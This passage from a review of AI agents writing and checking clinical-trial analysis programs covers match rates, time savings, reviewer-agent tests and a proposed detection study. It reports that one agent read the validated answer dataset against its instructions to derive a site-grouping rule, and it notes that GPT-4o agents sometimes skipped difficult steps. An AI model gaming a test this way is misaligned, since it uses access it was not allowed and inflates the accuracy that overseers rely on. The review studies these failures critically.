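| Cognitive test scores | 12,463 | 6 | 2 | 97.1% | 90.9% | 2 |

The averages ranged from 97.1% to 100%, but some of the mismatches were in variables that decide which score counts at each visit, so they can change the estimated effect of the drug. The two variables that matched least often were the visit number, which was wrong in about 1,130 records, and the flag for which records to analyse. Both were in the cognitive test score dataset. The system sorts datasets by difficulty before programming starts, and it had classified this one as suitable for full AI generation. It sent only ADSL to closer human review.

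The 11 flagged ambiguities were useful. One was whether a patient with an undated dosing record counts as treated, which can change every percentage in the safety tables. Yan and Zhang's figures contradict their conclusion that the outline had flagged the cause of every remaining mismatch. The outline flagged nothing in the laboratory data, yet the variable that marks a result as normal, high or low was wrong in about 1,400 records. They attribute this to different codes, such as N instead of NORMAL, but that should affect nearly every record, and only 4% were wrong.

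The output also passed all 13 logical tests, which checked, for example, that no patient appears twice and that treatment does not end before it starts. But 11 of the 54 variables still had mismatches. The tests can miss such errors because a wrong visit number, for instance, can satisfy every rule.

The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review. The outlines had 138 entries, so the reviewer spent an average of 20 seconds per entry, including the time to settle the ambiguities. Refining a few variables took another 10 to 15 minutes. Programmers who knew the data estimated that the same work would take three to five days by hand, but nobody timed the manual work.

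The code search also found that the agent's program for ADSL had read the validated ADSL dataset, the answer file for the test. The specification called for combining small trial sites into one group but did not define "small", so the agent worked out the rule from the finished data. A match on the site-grouping variable is therefore no evidence that the agent understood the rule. The outline had flagged this question, and the agent's instructions were to flag ambiguities and not to invent rules or use production outputs. The instructions failed because the agent could still open the file. Yan and Zhang expect access controls to prevent this in a real project.

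### Accuracy and error detection

Yan and Zhang planted no errors and had no production program to check, because they did not build the second agent that was meant to write it. The match rates therefore measure the agent's accuracy, which can be the same whether or not the check works. Suppose the agent and the production programmer each get five of 100 variables wrong, so the agent is 95% accurate. Comparing their results exposes all five production errors if the two are wrong on different variables, but none if they have the same wrong values for the same variables.

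The study does give a rough idea of how often false alarms would occur. If the production program had been entirely correct, comparing its output with the agent's would still have shown discrepancies in 11 of the 54 variables, or about one in five. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the reference may still contain the wrong scores that the R Consortium found.

The match rates may also be higher than the agent would achieve on other trials. The data have been public for years, and free tutorials build some of the same datasets, so Claude may have seen both in training. The study tested only one model. One of the two researchers had compiled the test package, and together they wrote the templates that guided the agent. They compared 27 of the 49 variables in ADSL without explaining the choice, and they do not say whether they measured the match rates before or after the extra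 refinement. They acknowledge that many real specifications are less clear than this one.

*Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), an older pilot, tested whether agents running GPT-4o could reproduce five Alzheimer's studies. The agents roughly matched most of the findings in three of the five, but they did not use exactly the published statistical methods in any of them. They sometimes skipped a difficult step or left out the adjustment for patients' characteristics. A team that used such an agent for validation would have spent much of its time on false alarms caused by the agent's own departures from the plan. Current models are far better, but the team still has to find out whose choice caused each discrepancy.

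### Agents as production programmers

In the Johnson & Johnson pilot, the agent wrote the production program. Nine experienced programmers used it to write R code for tables, listings and graphs from nine completed trials, and checked each output against the version the company had already validated. They made 329 attempts, including repeated rounds on the same output. In 55 attempts (one in six), the agent produced nothing they could evaluate.

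Accuracy improved with each round, but the programmers were correcting the agent against a known answer, which they would not have in a new trial. The first round is therefore the better guide to how the tool would perform. Rothe and colleagues also report a total score that is half accuracy, a quarter for running without errors and a quarter for producing any output, so a program that ran without errors but produced only wrong numbers would score 50%.

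The reported time savings are 73% for graphs, 59% for tables and 46% for listings. Company employees produced these figures for their own tool, and the paper describes them as subjective because the programmers estimated how long the conventional work would have taken. The time measured for the agent also ended when it delivered the code, before anyone ran it or checked the output. By this measure a table took 0.9 hours instead of an estimated 2.2, so 1.3 hours of checking and correction would eliminate the saving.

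The company's programmers remain responsible for the agent's code, which then goes through the usual validation. That validation depends on the risk of each output, so some AI-written programs may never be checked against a second program.

Researchers outside the drug industry have also checked agents' work by hand. In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall released a paper, written entirely by Claude Code, that extended an earlier study. Graham Straus audited it independently. Straus and Hall (2026) conclude that the mistakes in repeating and extending the original results were small and of a kind that people also make, but that the errors in entirely new analyses were much more severe. This is a subjective judgement of one paper, but it suggests that double programming matters most where an agent has no established analysis to follow.

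Whether the validation programmer finds a discrepancy also depends on how closely they look. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, on preparing data from a long-term study of young people. The weakest model's programs ran without warnings and produced plausible data, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the reference revealed the errors. The best model grouped ethnicity differently from the reference, yet all six regressions gave identical coefficients.

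Some teams may want a model to write the specification too. In *ClinAgent*, Yan (2026) tested this on a mid-stage heart trial, and the model's rules for deriving variables were right 72.1% of the time. Accuracy was above 96% for simple datasets but below 55% for complex ones. If two programmers followed that specification, about 28% of the derivations would be wrong in both programs, and comparing the programs would catch none of these errors. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because the test counted the original team's specification as correct and a different rule can sometimes be defensible.

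### Agents as reviewers

Planted errors are more common in tests of review. In *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues planted 40 errors in two large spreadsheets that estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. Three kinds of checker had five hours to find them, and a panel scored the results without knowing which checker had raised each flag. The study is due to appear at the November 2026 meeting of ISPOR, a society for health economics.

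| | Purpose-built agent | Two senior health economists | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 40 | 38 | 22 | 18 |
| Logic errors found, out of 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 85% | not reported | 31% |

If each error received one flag, the agent raised about seven false alarms and the general-purpose model about 40. The general-purpose model could not run calculations, which probably explains why it did poorly on logic errors, since these appear only when the spreadsheet recalculates. Economists normally have days for such a check, so the time limit hurt their results. The consultancy that built the agent also ran the test, so the agent's result is a company claim. Srivastava and colleagues recommend combining the agent with a senior expert, but none of the three groups in the test did this.

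*Automated quality control of health economic Excel models* reports that an agent found all the major and moderate problems in four industry spreadsheets. The agent was compared with a human check, so the comparison would not detect problems that both missed. It also does not show how well an agent would do in double programming, because the checkers examined finished spreadsheets and had no chance to make the same mistakes themselves.

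The test closest to clinical trial work comes from Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), statisticians at Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, they simulated ten cancer trials and made two copies of each trial's tables, one clean and one with 15 planted errors, such as a percentage that did not match its count. The language model only interprets the table labels, and ordinary programmed rules check the numbers. When they reworded the labels, the system missed one error in total and raised no false flags. Without the language model, it found about half of the errors.

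Seven biostatisticians each checked one set of tables without AI. They found 47% of the planted errors on average, and nearly half of their flags were false, but they had only 15 minutes to an hour. The system also had an advantage because the planted errors came from the same categories that its rules cover. Those rules mostly test whether numbers are consistent with each other. If a program used the wrong patient population in every table, the numbers could all be consistent, and only a second program or a careful reading of the plan would expose the mistake.

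### A test that would measure detection

Lu and colleagues' use of clean and faulty copies would suit a test of double programming. The researchers would start with a completed trial whose data and code have never been public, so that no model could have learned the answers. Statisticians would check its reference datasets by hand against the analysis plan and patient records. The researchers would then introduce faults of known kinds:

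| Fault | Where the researchers put it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A filter drops one visit | Production program | Whether the validation program gets the variable right |
| A software default replaces the planned method for tied event times | Production program | Whether the validation programmer sets the option from the plan |
| A vague line with a known intended meaning | Specification | How often both programmers choose the same wrong reading |
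| A missing placebo clause that the analysis plan includes | Specification | Whether either programmer goes back to the plan |
| A score repeated from the previous visit | Source data | Whether anyone checks the data against patient records |

The vague lines in the specification matter most because both programmers could easily make the same mistake on them. The researchers could find these lines in the trial's history. If a programmer once asked what a line meant and the statistician rewrote it, the researchers would restore the old wording and treat the statistician's answer as the correct reading. Both programmers would have to write their programs from scratch, since a finished production program would already follow one reading.

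Researchers can pair the same programs in several ways after they are written. Suppose ten people, ten sessions of one model and ten sessions of another developer's model each write a program from the faulty specification. The 30 programs give 45 pairs written by people, 45 pairs from each model, 100 pairs that combine the two models, and 200 pairs of a person and an agent, in which either program can be the production program. The pairs are not independent because each program appears in many of them, so a useful answer needs at least ten programs of each kind.

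For each pair, the researchers would count the production errors that the first comparison exposed and the ones that the team then corrected properly. They would also count the false alarms on both copies, meaning discrepancies where the production program was right, and the hours spent on them. An invented example shows why they matter:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors exposed, out of 40 | 36 | 30 |
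| False alarms | 60 | 5 |
| Hours, at half an hour per discrepancy | 48 | 17.5 |

Pair A finds six more errors than Pair B but takes 30.5 more hours, about five hours per extra error. That is little time for a trial's main result but a lot for a listing that few people will read. Forty errors are too few to be sure that Pair A is better, since the 95% interval for its catch rate, about 77% to 96%, overlaps with Pair B's. If the pairs were tested on separate sets of errors, each set would need about 100 errors to give an 80% chance of showing a difference of this size. Fewer would be enough if both pairs were tested on the same errors.

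The people who choose the faults should not be developers of a tool under test, and they should draw on real mistakes. In later work, Lu and colleagues intend to take theirs from past validation records and from the corrections that companies and the FDA have published for their briefing documents. The researchers also need to block the agents' access to the reference datasets and record every file the agents open. Comparing the results with those of a group that spends the same number of hours only reviewing the production program would show whether a second program is worth the effort.

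Writing the human programs would take the most time. Yan and Zhang collected an estimate of three to five days for five datasets, so ten programmers would need 30 to 50 working days in total. The 20 agent sessions would take hours, plus the time people spend approving their outlines.
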